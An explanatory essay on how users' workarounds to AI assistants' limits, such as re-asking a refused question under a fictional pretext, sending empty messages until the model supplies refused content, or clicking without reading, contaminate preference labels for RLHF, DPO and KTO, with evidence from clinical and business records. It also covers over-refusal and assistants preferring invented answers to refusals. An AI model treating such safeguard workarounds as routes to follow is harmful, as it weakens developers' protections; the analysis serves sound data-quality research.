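# Users' workarounds in AI feedback data: what they do to preference labels and what filtering they need

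## How a user's workaround becomes training data

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in stages, and the later stages use people's judgements of the assistants' answers. Paid annotators supply many of these judgements. Users supply others by pressing a thumbs-up button or by how they continue the conversation.

When an AI assistant refuses a request or stops halfway through a long document, the user may find another way to get the job done. Researchers who study office software call this a workaround, and they have found that workarounds can leave unreliable records, as when a clerk types nonsense into a compulsory field. Conversations with an assistant are also records, and a company may later train on them. It is an open question whether workarounds make that training data unreliable in the same way, and what a developer would have to filter out first.

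### Workarounds and the limits behind them

The standard definition of a workaround comes from a 1986 paper by Leslie Gasser on computing and routine work. Gasser defined working around as deliberately using a computer in ways its designers had not intended, or doing the work by other means. *A chronology of definitions*, a history of the term, traces this to what Gasser called resource slip, in which a task needs more time, money, attention or technology than the worker has, or the resources are of the wrong quality. People can respond by fitting, augmenting or working around.

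Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, widened the definition to any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that gets past an obstacle. The obstacle can be a software fault, a company rule or a manager's expectation. Someone must see it as blocking a goal, think of another route and be able to take it, so accidents do not count. Alter's workarounds range from entirely ethical to fraudulent. In one of his examples, call-centre staff selling insurance had to enter customer details before the system would show them a price, so they typed in dummy data to get the quote.

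Applied to AI assistants, a "workaround" means deliberately using a system in a way it wasn't intended to be used, to reach a goal the system obstructs. A product constraint is any limit that the assistant or its interface sets. The University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* (2026) mentions everyday triggers for workarounds, such as applications that are too slow or that demand information the user doesn't have or would rather not share.

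A few invented cases show the range of workarounds people use with assistants. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, the assistant refuses to answer, and the nurse asks again, posing as a crime novelist. A length cap cuts off a long answer, so the user types "continue". A usage cap limits how many messages a user can send in an afternoon, so the user packs six questions into one. An assistant cannot make a spreadsheet, so the user asks for rows of comma-separated text and pastes them into one. An interface shows two answers and will not continue until the user picks the better one, so a user in a hurry clicks the left-hand answer without reading either.

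### From clicks and follow-ups to labels

Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the two common forms in live products: thumbs up or down on a single response, and a choice between two responses side by side. He reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, whose content was so similar that choosing between them would have provided little information. He writes that the effect of small changes to such an interface on what people click is not well studied.

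Ratings are also scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as thumbs ratings, and that asking too often can lower satisfaction. Developers therefore have a reason to look at implicit feedback, meaning judgements inferred from behaviour such as rephrasing a request, thanking the model or keeping an edit.

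Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in the messages users send after an answer. They sorted it into one positive category, praise, and four negative ones: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. All five categories treat the user's message as a judgment of the previous response, which can be unfair. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The remark counts as a correction, though the first recipe may have been a good reply to the original request. When they had a model pick out the feedback that ought to apply to everyone asking the same question, it selected 47.9 percent of cases.

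Feedback of either kind can enter training in three forms. A fine-tuning example is a prompt with a response worth imitating, and training makes that response more probable word by word. The response can be one that earned praise or one that has been repaired. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, using the complaint as a guide. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which is better, which is what a two-answer interface produces. A binary label marks a single response as good or bad, as a thumbs button does.

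A preference label records either that one response is better than another (a pair) or that a single response is good or bad (a binary label). Both kinds are inherently coarse. Lambert notes that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a two-way signal for training.

### How a model learns from a label

The older route runs through a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to score responses, whose scores then steer the assistant's training. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

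P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people recorded as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

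Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. In their method, DPO, the assistant's own probabilities stand in for the score. A response scores highly if the model now finds it more probable than the starting version did:

score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

Here β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from the other's. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of its rival, and the step is larger where the model's current ranking contradicts the label. This weighting makes sense if the labels are right, but a wrong label produces the largest steps where the model had ranked the responses correctly.

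KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, drew on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. The method computes the same kind of score as DPO for each response, then compares it with a reference level that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version. Good responses should end up above that level and bad ones below it, and the developer can weight the two kinds differently. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it could match DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. KTO appeals to companies with live products because good-or-bad labels are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs, and a user's thumbs-up can serve as a label almost unchanged.

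These formulas don't represent the reason for a click. The calculation is the same even if a user pressed the button out of relief or to make a pop-up go away.

### A thumbs-up for a report in four pieces

Suppose a user asks for a 6,000-word report on the history of a local canal. The product cuts each answer off at about 1,500 words, so the first one stops in the middle of a sentence. She types "continue" three times to get the other three pieces, then copies all four into a word processor and smooths the transitions. The report is good, so she goes back to the conversation and clicks the thumbs-up under the last piece, because that is the part on her screen.

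| In the log | How a developer might read it | What the user meant |
|---|---|---|
| A thumbs-up on the fourth piece | The fourth piece is a good reply to "continue" | The whole report is good |
| Three messages consisting of "continue" | No feedback, or a complaint that something is missing | The length cap got in the way |
| No trace of the joined document | Nothing to read | One unbroken report would have been better |

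The thumbs-up has become a contaminated label, meaning a preference label that records how the user dealt with a constraint but that the developer reads as a judgement of the response. A KTO dataset would treat the fourth piece as a desirable reply to everything before it, even though that piece may start mid-sentence. Lambert writes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt and leave earlier turns out of the training calculation, in which case the first three pieces would not be credited. If a developer instead credited every response in the conversation, three answers that broke off too soon would count as good ones. The user rated the joined report, so the label would fit only if someone joined the pieces before training.

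A side-by-side comparison would not have captured what she wanted either. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is only better than the alternatives shown, and she was never shown a complete report in a single response.

Real logs contain messages much like hers. Liu and colleagues labelled 443 user turns by hand, including "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They read the first half as praise and the second as negative feedback. They kept one label per message, so they used a fixed order of priority to choose it. Only 5 of the 443 turns fell into more than one category, so open conflict within a message was rare in their sample. Conflict between channels could be more common, though nobody has counted it. In the canal conversation, the same length cap could lead to a good mark from the button and bad marks from the text.

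One such label does no harm worth mentioning. Many of them might, if they lean the same way instead of cancelling out.

### Workarounds and data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately planting examples in training data to change how a model behaves. Both poisoning and workarounds can produce misleading labels, but they differ in intent. The canal user is trying to get a report, not to change a future model, and may not know that her click can reach a training set.

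Alter draws a similar line for office systems when he excludes sabotage and attacks by people who are neither participants in the work nor their direct managers. His test depends on who is acting, which helps little with a public assistant, where anyone with an account is a participant. Intent is a better test for unclear cases. Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model to encourage it to continue harmful tasks. These users were manipulating the model, but they were trying to influence the current conversation, so their praise counts as a workaround. However, the log doesn't record intent, so a thumbs-up from a poisoner looks the same as one from a satisfied jailbreaker to anyone cleaning the data.

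### Whose conversations may enter training

The large consumer assistants all reserve some right to learn from their users. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business and API customers by default (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic generally needs the user's permission to use consumer chats to improve Claude, except when conversations are flagged for safety review (*Is my data used for model training?*). Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, according to the August 2026 questions and answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations unless the user opts out, but excludes minors, people who have not signed in, and users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft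 also lists aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections among the data its models can learn from. James (2026) reports that Grok and Meta AI also collect conversations to improve their responses (*How to stop AI companies from training on your data*).

Even if a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a response in it a thumbs up or down. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such a rating and may train on it. When a user with Keep Activity off sends Google feedback, it includes the last 24 hours of that user's chats. These companies can therefore collect the workaround along with the rating, and Google can perhaps also collect an earlier chat that the user abandoned after a refusal.

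However, a company with permission to train on its users' choices may not do so. Lambert writes that, depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or only use them to compare models. He describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular models. The share that comes from ordinary users is not public.

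In theory, a workaround can become a training label, and the formulas show how a misread label would affect training. It is still unknown whether this happens often and consistently enough to make a model worse. No published study appears to follow workarounds from a live product into a preference dataset and then test the model trained on it. Researchers have measured parts of this process separately, in experiments with awkward forms, in conversation logs and in training runs with slanted labels, and a few companies have described what happened when they trained on live feedback, but the links between these parts are inferred.

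## What workarounds do to records in business and clinical software

Office staff and nurses worked around software long before chat assistants existed, and researchers have studied the resulting records. In the field, it is often hard to know what the correct entry would have been, but in an experiment researchers supply the correct data and can measure how much of it remains in the records.

### Typing in data that does not fit the form

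Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, ran an experiment with 15 people. They built three small applications for entering exam grades, registering new employees and signing people up to a conference. Each participant had 26 records to enter in each application. Eleven fitted the form, and the researchers designed the other 15 not to fit. For instance, one exam total was 105, though grades normally stopped at 100. A website rating was a percentage, but the form required a score from 1 to 5. Some employees had several phone numbers, but the form had only one box for them.

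In total, participants received 675 records that did not fit (15 people, three applications, 15 records each). The researchers told participants they would be entering data but didn't mention workarounds. Sessions lasted an hour and a half on average. One researcher then labelled what each participant had done with each of these records, using five types, and another reviewed the labels.

| Type | What the participant did | Example |
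|---|---|---|
| Data adjustment | Changed the data until the form would take it | Choosing "Pasta (veg)" for a guest whose record said pasta with meat |
| Functional adjustment | Used part of the form for something else | Typing bonus points into the box meant for feedback to the student |
| Fallback | Turned to a general alternative | Describing the problem in a comment box that covers all the records |
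| Data loss | Cut or dropped part of the data, with no particular strategy | Entering the first of three phone numbers |
| No workaround | Made no attempt to resolve the problem | Skipping a value that looked like nonsense |

Each workaround also received a quality score from 1 to 4, based on how much of the original meaning survived. A 4 meant the participant had entered the awkward data prominently. A 3 meant the data was recorded only indirectly, for example in another part of the application. A 2 meant partial loss, and a 1 meant significant loss. Skipped data received no score.

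Participants used a workaround on about 97 percent of the awkward records, and five participants skipped the other 22. In 245 records, the participant combined two types of workaround, most often by changing the data and then leaving a comment to explain the change. Functional and data adjustments were the most common types, and participants typically cut data only when nothing else would work.

Quality was lowest for data loss and rose through fallback, data adjustment and functional adjustment, with a rank correlation of 0.757, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings. That figure is probably too high, because Zaheri and colleagues saw the ordering in their quality scores and then tested it on the same scores. The definitions also raise the correlation, since a type defined as cutting or omitting data can hardly score well on a scale of how much data survived. The 898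 scored workarounds also came from only 15 people. It is easier to trust the more modest finding that scores of 3 and 4 were more common than scores of 1 and 2 for every kind of form control, which means that people who couldn't enter something properly usually found some way to record it.

### Meaning that survives in the wrong place

Much of the meaning survived the workarounds in the experiment, which complicates the usual account that workarounds simply destroy data. But it often survived in a field where only an informed reader would look for it. Participants in the grading application used the student feedback box and a checkbox to mark records as suspicious. In the conference application, some ticked "allergic" for guests with no recorded allergy because it helped them indicate a dietary preference. A colleague who reads the whole form might work out what they meant, but a program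 that counts ticks in the "allergic" column will count these guests as having allergies.

Sometimes a workaround stops causing problems because everyone learns it. Zaheri and colleagues describe programmers who draw diagrams in a modelling tool called Ecore and need to show that a quantity has no upper limit. The field for the limit accepts only whole numbers, so they enter an arbitrary value such as −1 or 1000. This workaround is now a documented feature of the software. A −1 is unlikely to mislead anyone, since no real maximum is negative, but a reader who didn't know the convention could mistake 1000 for a real limit.

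Quality was also lower with fixed options, such as radio buttons and drop-down lists, than with controls that accept any value within a range, such as sliders and date pickers. This was the only statistically significant difference between kinds of control. With sliders and date pickers, participants tended to enter a value the control allowed and put the remaining information in a nearby text box. The phone number box in the employee form accepted free text and could hold several numbers, but participants tended to enter only one, apparently because a single box suggested that only one was wanted. The experiment did not include rating buttons, but a thumbs-up or a forced choice between two answers is also a fixed option, and a user with a more complicated opinion may have nowhere to record the rest of it.

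Participants who met the same kind of problem five times in one application also nearly always dealt with it in the same way. Zaheri and colleagues report perfect consistency in 88.1 percent of cases, where a case is one participant using one application. They put the number of cases at 45, but 88.1 percent is not a possible share of 45. It matches 37 out of 42, so three cases may have been left out of the calculation. The least consistent case scored 0.87, or about 13 records in 15. Participants also got faster with repetition, though that correlation was weak.

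A habit like this alters each record it affects in the same way. However, the consistency score compares participants only with themselves. Across the whole group, the kind of problem was only moderately associated with the type of workaround (0.283 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that different people often handled the same problem differently. In a large dataset, individual habits might partly offset one another, but not if the form led everyone to the same workaround.

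Asking people about their workarounds would miss some of the people who use them. In the exit survey, 12 of the 15 participants agreed that they had found another way to enter the difficult records. But the group skipped only 22 records in total, so each participant must have worked around at least 23 of their own 45. The other three participants had therefore done this repeatedly but did not agree that they had.

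The participants were unusually technical. Of the 17 volunteers, including two in a pilot round, 14 had a background in computer science and the other three had engineering degrees. The data was invented, so a careless entry could not give anyone a wrong grade or leave anyone without a meal. Participants knew that someone was studying how they entered data, which may have made them more inventive or more conscientious than they would be at work. They also had nothing to gain from entering one value over another, whereas people in real jobs often do.

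### Entries that unlock something

For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a large hospital in Zhejiang, China. One said that nurses need a doctor's order to restrain a patient, and that doctors give one only if the patient's risk score is fairly high, so nurses sometimes overstate the risk. Another described the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure ulcers, with lower scores meaning higher risk. The hospital can charge a high-risk fee only for scores of 18 or below, so nurses sometimes score patients lower to qualify.

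In both cases the rule determines the direction of the error. Nurses have a reason to overstate risk and no matching reason to understate it, so too many patients would be recorded as high-risk in a dataset of these scores. Collecting more scores from the same hospital would not correct this.

Nurses made other false entries because they had too much to do. Critical-care charts at the hospital need data every hour, and a busy nurse with a stable patient might fill in an hour from the hours around it. One nurse recorded everyone in rooms 9 to 16 as lying on their left side at ten o'clock and on their right at twelve. Another marked blood transfusions as finished at the time calculated from a formula, while the blood was still running. Nurses also recorded that they had explained new medicines when they had not.

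Some of what the nurses described was simple error. For nearly half a month, one patient's record listed a tube in the left nostril when it was in the right. This is not a workaround by Alter's definition, since nobody did it to get past an obstacle, but on the screen it looks the same as a wrong entry caused by one.

Wang and colleagues did not compare the nurses' accounts with the charts, and they deliberately recruited nurses who were involved in the hospital's information systems. The interviews therefore show what kinds of false entry occur and why, but can't show how often they occur.

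### Clean scans of the wrong thing

Workarounds are easier to count in a system that logs every step, such as the barcode systems many hospitals use to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. It then records the dose as given.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the software's logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes, including chewed wristbands, dead batteries, computer carts too big for the patients' rooms, and medicine barcodes covered by labels reminding nurses to scan them.

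Several of these workarounds produce a record that looks correct but describes something that did not happen. Staff made spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their belts. The software accepts a scan of a copy as a scan of the patient. A nurse giving several tablets might scan one packet several times, assuming the others were the same. If a syringe held 10 mg of morphine and the order was for 4 mg, the nurse might give 4 mg and leave the record at 10 mg, because documenting a partial dose took extra steps.

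Other workarounds are visible in the log. When a scan fails or triggers an alert, the nurse can override the system but must give a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check on the medicine for 10.3 percent of about 308,000 doses, and the check on the patient 4.2 percent of the time. Koppel and colleagues warn that overrides do not measure how common workarounds are. A nurse who scans a correct barcode on a doorjamb doesn't need an override, so the count leaves out some of the entries most likely to mislead a later reader.

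The recorded reasons were not very informative either. Of the 31,772 medication overrides whose reasons the researchers could classify, 24,620 were attributed to the barcode not scanning, with no indication of whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. The box for explaining a workaround is another compulsory field, and a nurse with a patient waiting has good reason to fill it in as briefly as possible.

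None of the workarounds was malicious, and the systems were still useful. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could make more likely, but they did not measure harm to patients.

The problem has persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications and found departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations. A nurse can break the policy and still leave an accurate record, so this figure isn't an error rate. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found that the technology could easily lose its benefits if it fit poorly with clinical work.

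*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* reports that physicians sometimes order the wrong drug on purpose so that the software's alert will suggest the right one. They are using the alert as a search tool, but someone reading the log would see a prescribing error that the software caught.

### Records that agree with one another

An organisation that doubts its records will usually check them against each other. This works for careless entries, but much less well when people have already adjusted the records to agree.

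Wibisono (2024), in *Workarounds produce pseudo-data quality*, studied four Indonesian organisations whose staff had to produce reports for managers. When employees could not access the original data, they met the immediate need by reinterpreting the data they had. Wibisono calls the result pseudo-data quality. The figures are consistent across the available sources and good enough for an acceptable report, but they might not reflect the actual transactions. Wibisono warns that this could cause financial loss and damage to reputation. The nurses' charts could have the same problem. An hourly entry filled in from the entries around it leaves no gap or suspicious jump, and may look tidier than a real measurement.

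Pseudo-quality data would be hard to catch with ordinary checks. *Approaches to Identifying Data Quality Issues* draws on five field studies of employees who vet data before it goes into reports, and identifies five approaches: data templates, validation by a supervisor, and checks of accuracy, consistency and completeness. Pseudo-quality data should pass the template, consistency and completeness checks, because employees shaped it to be usable in those ways. A supervisor who sees only the finished figures has little basis for questioning them. An accuracy check could expose the problem, but it requires the original source, and the problem arose because that source was missing.

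People who enter data may not know that their workarounds are damaging the records. For *Workarounds in an SAP environment*, Drum, Pernsteiner and Revak (2017) interviewed system designers and advisers at a multinational that was several years into installing SAP, software that links a company's accounts to its other operations. According to the interviews, workarounds had made the accounting information less complete, less accurate and more slanted towards particular results. Users often did not understand how their tasks fitted into the larger process, so they did not know how their shortcuts affected later figures. The study covers one company, and designers and advisers may be quicker than ordinary users to see a workaround as a problem. A clerk can at least telephone the accounts department, but someone rating a chatbot's answer has no way of seeing the dataset that the rating might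 end up in.

Process mining, in which analysts use a system's event logs to reconstruct how work gets done, has a similar problem. *Workarounds as a Cause of Mismatches in Business Processes* (Bartelheimer, Löhr and colleagues, 2025) describes how workarounds can make the logged events differ from what employees actually did. An analyst who has only the log could then reconstruct an orderly process that employees don't follow.

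Some workarounds leave no record to check. At a financial services company with about 900 employees, staff who were supposed to look things up in a central document system often telephoned the IT department or asked a colleague instead. Researchers interviewed 34 employees and then surveyed 247 of the system's users. Less satisfied users were more likely to avoid the system (a standardised coefficient of −0.47), and those who avoided it reported getting less benefit from it (−0.40). These are survey answers from one company at one point in time, so they cannot establish cause and effect, and they do not measure whether the information in the system was accurate. They do suggest that the system's logs may over-represent satisfied users, because dissatisfied users are more likely to go elsewhere. The same could happen when users give up on an AI assistant and take their questions elsewhere.

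### What happens to a model trained on these records

The next step would be to train one predictive model on records affected by workarounds and another on corrected versions of the same records, then compare the two. I found no study that has done this. There are only warnings, one fairly similar experiment and some evidence that small errors may not matter much.

A nurse whom Wang and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a model for predicting pressure ulcers depends on records of how long patients stay in bed and how often someone changes their position. She asked what the point of developing the model was if those records were wrong. Her concern was plausible, because a colleague had described recording the same position for eight rooms at once.

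Workarounds can also affect the recorded time of an entry. Nurses often write up their observations later and estimate when they made them. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide to building hospital prediction models, gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20. If a developer trusts the 8:20 timestamp when training a model to make predictions at nine o'clock, the model will learn from information that nobody had entered by then. It will look good on historical data but do worse on the ward, where that information is not yet available at nine.

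*Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, a review, calls wrong recorded times "disturbingly common" and says they hinder the development of machine-learning models that generalise. It does not quantify this effect. Many of the timing problems it covers come from medical devices and storage systems, so workarounds can explain only some of them.

Clinicians often write a patient's note by pasting in an earlier one and editing it. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that outpatient notes at one academic medical centre grew 60 percent longer between 2009 and 2018, while the share of repeated text rose by 11 percentage points. By 2018, in 38 of the 46 specialties, the typical note had more text identical to the patient's previous note than new text.

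*Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* measured this repetition in a large collection of patient notes and ran controlled experiments on how it affects two text-mining tasks: finding words that tend to occur together, and grouping words into topics. Repetition biased the results of both. These methods rely on statistical assumptions about how words are distributed, and pasted text violates them. If a doctor pastes one sentence into ten notes, the software counts it as ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Closer analysis suggested that the bias came from details specific to individual patients, which were repeated across their notes.

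This is a measured effect of a shortcut on a model, but copying differs from contaminating a label. Record systems often allow copying, so it isn't always a workaround. The pasted sentences may also be true, in which case the damage comes from counting them too often. And the experiments used methods that count words, which work very differently from the training of a modern assistant. The over-counting problem might carry over to preference datasets. A few heavy users with the same habit could fill many rows, and a developer who treated each row as an independent opinion would give that habit too much weight.

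There is also evidence that clinical records can be fairly accurate. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that doctors dose using blood tests and, increasingly, a computer model. For *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, researchers watched nurses on two hospital wards and compared the actual times of doses and blood samples with the recorded ones. The staff knew about the study but not that it concerned the quality of their records. Of 143 doses, 128 began within 15 minutes of the recorded time, and 85 of 105 blood samples were taken within 15 minutes of theirs. In simulations, errors of 15 or 30 minutes had an acceptable effect on judging whether a patient's vancomycin exposure was on target. A few errors were larger, up to 67 minutes, and the team trained nurses to avoid those.

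So a model can tolerate small errors in its records, at least when the quantity being estimated changes slowly. The simulation applies less to a risk score that nurses raise whenever they need a restraint order, because that error can be large and is always in the same direction.

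## What kind of error a workaround puts into a label

Errors in preference labels can be systematic, all leaning one way as the nurses' inflated risk scores did, or random. Random errors are unrelated to the response's content and tend to average out. Systematic errors follow some feature of the response or the user, such as a dislike of being refused, and collecting more labels does not remove them. A workaround can produce either kind, depending on which limit the user was trying to get past.

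### From forms to chats

Zaheri and colleagues saw people deal with awkward forms in five ways, each with a rough counterpart in a conversation with an assistant. The matching below is an untested analogy.

| Response to a form | Counterpart in a chat | What reaches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Data adjustment | Disguising a request until the assistant accepts it | A rating attached to the disguised request |
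| Functional adjustment | Praising an answer to keep the model going | An instruction that looks like approval |
| Fallback | Explaining the problem in a comment or a follow-up message | The explanation, if the developer keeps the text with the rating |
| Data loss | Picking the less bad of two wrong answers | "This one is better", without "both are wrong" |
| No workaround | Giving up and leaving | Nothing |

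Functional adjustment is easy to find in practice. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, describes a pane that lists several suggestions so that the user can choose one. Some programmers used it to collect snippets from different suggestions, or took repetition in the list as a sign that the assistant was confident. One participant copied a single line out of a longer suggestion. A developer who recorded that as a preference for the whole suggestion would be counting the other lines as preferred without evidence that they were.

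Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public chatbot logs and found that in one set of GPT-3.5 conversations on risky topics, 41 percent of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. These users sent empty messages to make the model try again, and the new reply often contained what it had just refused to provide.

The analogy has an important limit, because a preference often has no true value to compare it with. Zaheri and colleagues could score each form entry because they had written the record that the participant was copying. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had separate criteria to apply, unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification. Even so, their best agreement on any criterion was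 about 27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is complete agreement, and some scores were below zero.

People agree more often on some other comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that 72 to 83 percent of visitors' votes matched those of graduate students who had fact-checked the answers. A sizeable minority of apparently sincere votes still went the other way.

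A contaminated label is therefore better defined by which question the user was answering than by whether it departs from the user's true preference. The developer wants to know whether this was a good response to this prompt, but the user may be reporting that they didn't get what they wanted or that the product is annoying, or may not be answering any question at all.

Refusals can be checked against the developer's policy. A refusal is valid if the policy calls for it, and an over-refusal if the policy would allow the request. Users can reasonably think the policy is wrong, so this check can only show whether the model did what the developer intended.

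### What the label means depends on the limit

The nurse who asked about a dangerous dose of painkiller was refused, then asked again as a crime novelist. If the policy allows her original question, the refusal was a mistake, so a thumbs-down on it is correct and the developer should keep that label. Her thumbs-up for the eventual answer is also fair, but the log attaches it to a request about a novel. It should be read as a sign that the answer would have been a good reply to her original question. A model trained on the exchange as logged might become more helpful to crime novelists while still refusing nurses.

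Over-refusals may account for many of the refusals that users complain about. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes on nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. A classifier with 88 percent accuracy on test responses identified 2,655 answers as ethical refusals, in which the model declined on grounds such as safety or legality. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70 percent of the prompts that led to these refusals, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. An unflagged prompt could still break a particular developer's rules, so 70 percent is not an over-refusal rate.

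When a user sincerely dislikes a valid refusal, the thumbs-down correctly records that they wanted something the developer had decided not to provide. It is not evidence that the refusal was a bad response under the policy, so it should not lower the refusal's score. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons overall and 4 percent of those against ordinary answers, while ordinary answers won 36 percent of theirs. Refusals of flagged prompts won slightly more often than refusals of unflagged ones (11 percent against 7), but they still lost about four times as often as they won.

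That small difference suggests that ratings are a poor way to tell valid refusals from over-refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, provides similar evidence. How the model responded, for example by refusing outright or complying in part, accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants thought the response was, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04 percent. Participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals.

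Sometimes the product imposes the limit, as with the length cap that split the canal report into four pieces. A rating given under such a limit is useful to the product's designers, and it can help compare two responses that faced the same limit. It does not show that the model should have responded differently, because no response could have avoided the limit.

The risk is that training rewards the model for answering as if the limit didn't exist. Pasch also looked at technical refusals, such as telling a user who asks for the current gold price that the model has no live data. These won 16 percent of the time, more often than ethical refusals but far less often than ordinary answers. A made-up price might well have won more often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people both correct and invented answers, and most groups also saw refusals.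 Participants were more satisfied with the invented answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Training on people's satisfaction ratings can therefore have a different effect from training on the same people's accuracy ratings.

Finally, the user may be working around the feedback form itself. Someone who clicks the left-hand answer just to dismiss a comparison has not judged either response, so there is no preference to record.

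### Clicking to make the question go away

Zhao and colleagues write that they cannot estimate the share of careless votes on Chatbot Arena because nobody has studied how its average visitor behaves. Careless votes are also hard to identify, since a random click looks much like an honest difference of opinion.

Three complaints on OpenAI's user forum show that some users work around requests to compare answers, but not how often this happens. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes finding ChatGPT's side-by-side answers hard to read on an iPad and, when short of time, skipping them or picking one at random. *Stupid Feature* objects to having to choose between two wrong answers or two identical ones. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user reports deleting the chat when asked to choose.

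Tamara Broderick of MIT told MIT News that users had sometimes chosen an answer that seemed clearly worse than the other. She suggested that they might have misclicked, not been paying attention, or not known which was better.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built a coding extension that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, Shift-Tab accepts the bottom one, and continuing to type rejects both. The software shuffles the order, so the better suggestion should be on top about half the time, but users chose the top one in 86 percent of votes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a difference of only 5.1 percent between the two positions among its annotators, and part of that may have come from stronger models supplying more of the second responses.

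As a rough estimate, suppose some votes always go to the top suggestion and the rest go to the better one, which is the top one half the time. For the top suggestion to get 86 percent of all votes, 72 percent would have to be automatic (72 plus half of the remaining 28). Those automatic votes would carry no information about which suggestion is better.

That doesn't mean 72 percent of these programmers were dismissing a question. Programmers took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, and Chi and colleagues conclude that they didn't choose the top one automatically. Six seconds may be long enough to read one suggestion and decide that it will do. Some users may also have assumed that the software put the best suggestion first, as participants in *Grounded Copilot* did with their list. In either case, the vote means that the suggestion was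 good enough, although the log appears to record a comparison between the two.

The design of the form probably matters as well. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chatbot Arena offers buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so a visitor who can't choose can say so. But the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which gives a curious visitor a reason to vote without reading. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's version, which also reveals the names after the user submits feedback. That site is popular in schools and universities, where some pupils may submit feedback just to reach the next screen.

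### A worked example

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score gap that a reward model would learn from a given set of labels:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

A is a valid refusal, and B is an answer that complies with the same request. P is the share of labels that prefer A, and ln is the natural logarithm. This example uses invented shares to show how the two kinds of error behave.

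| Where the labels come from | Share preferring the refusal | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judges only | 80% | +1.39 |
| The same judges, with one label in five flipped at random | 68% | +0.75 |
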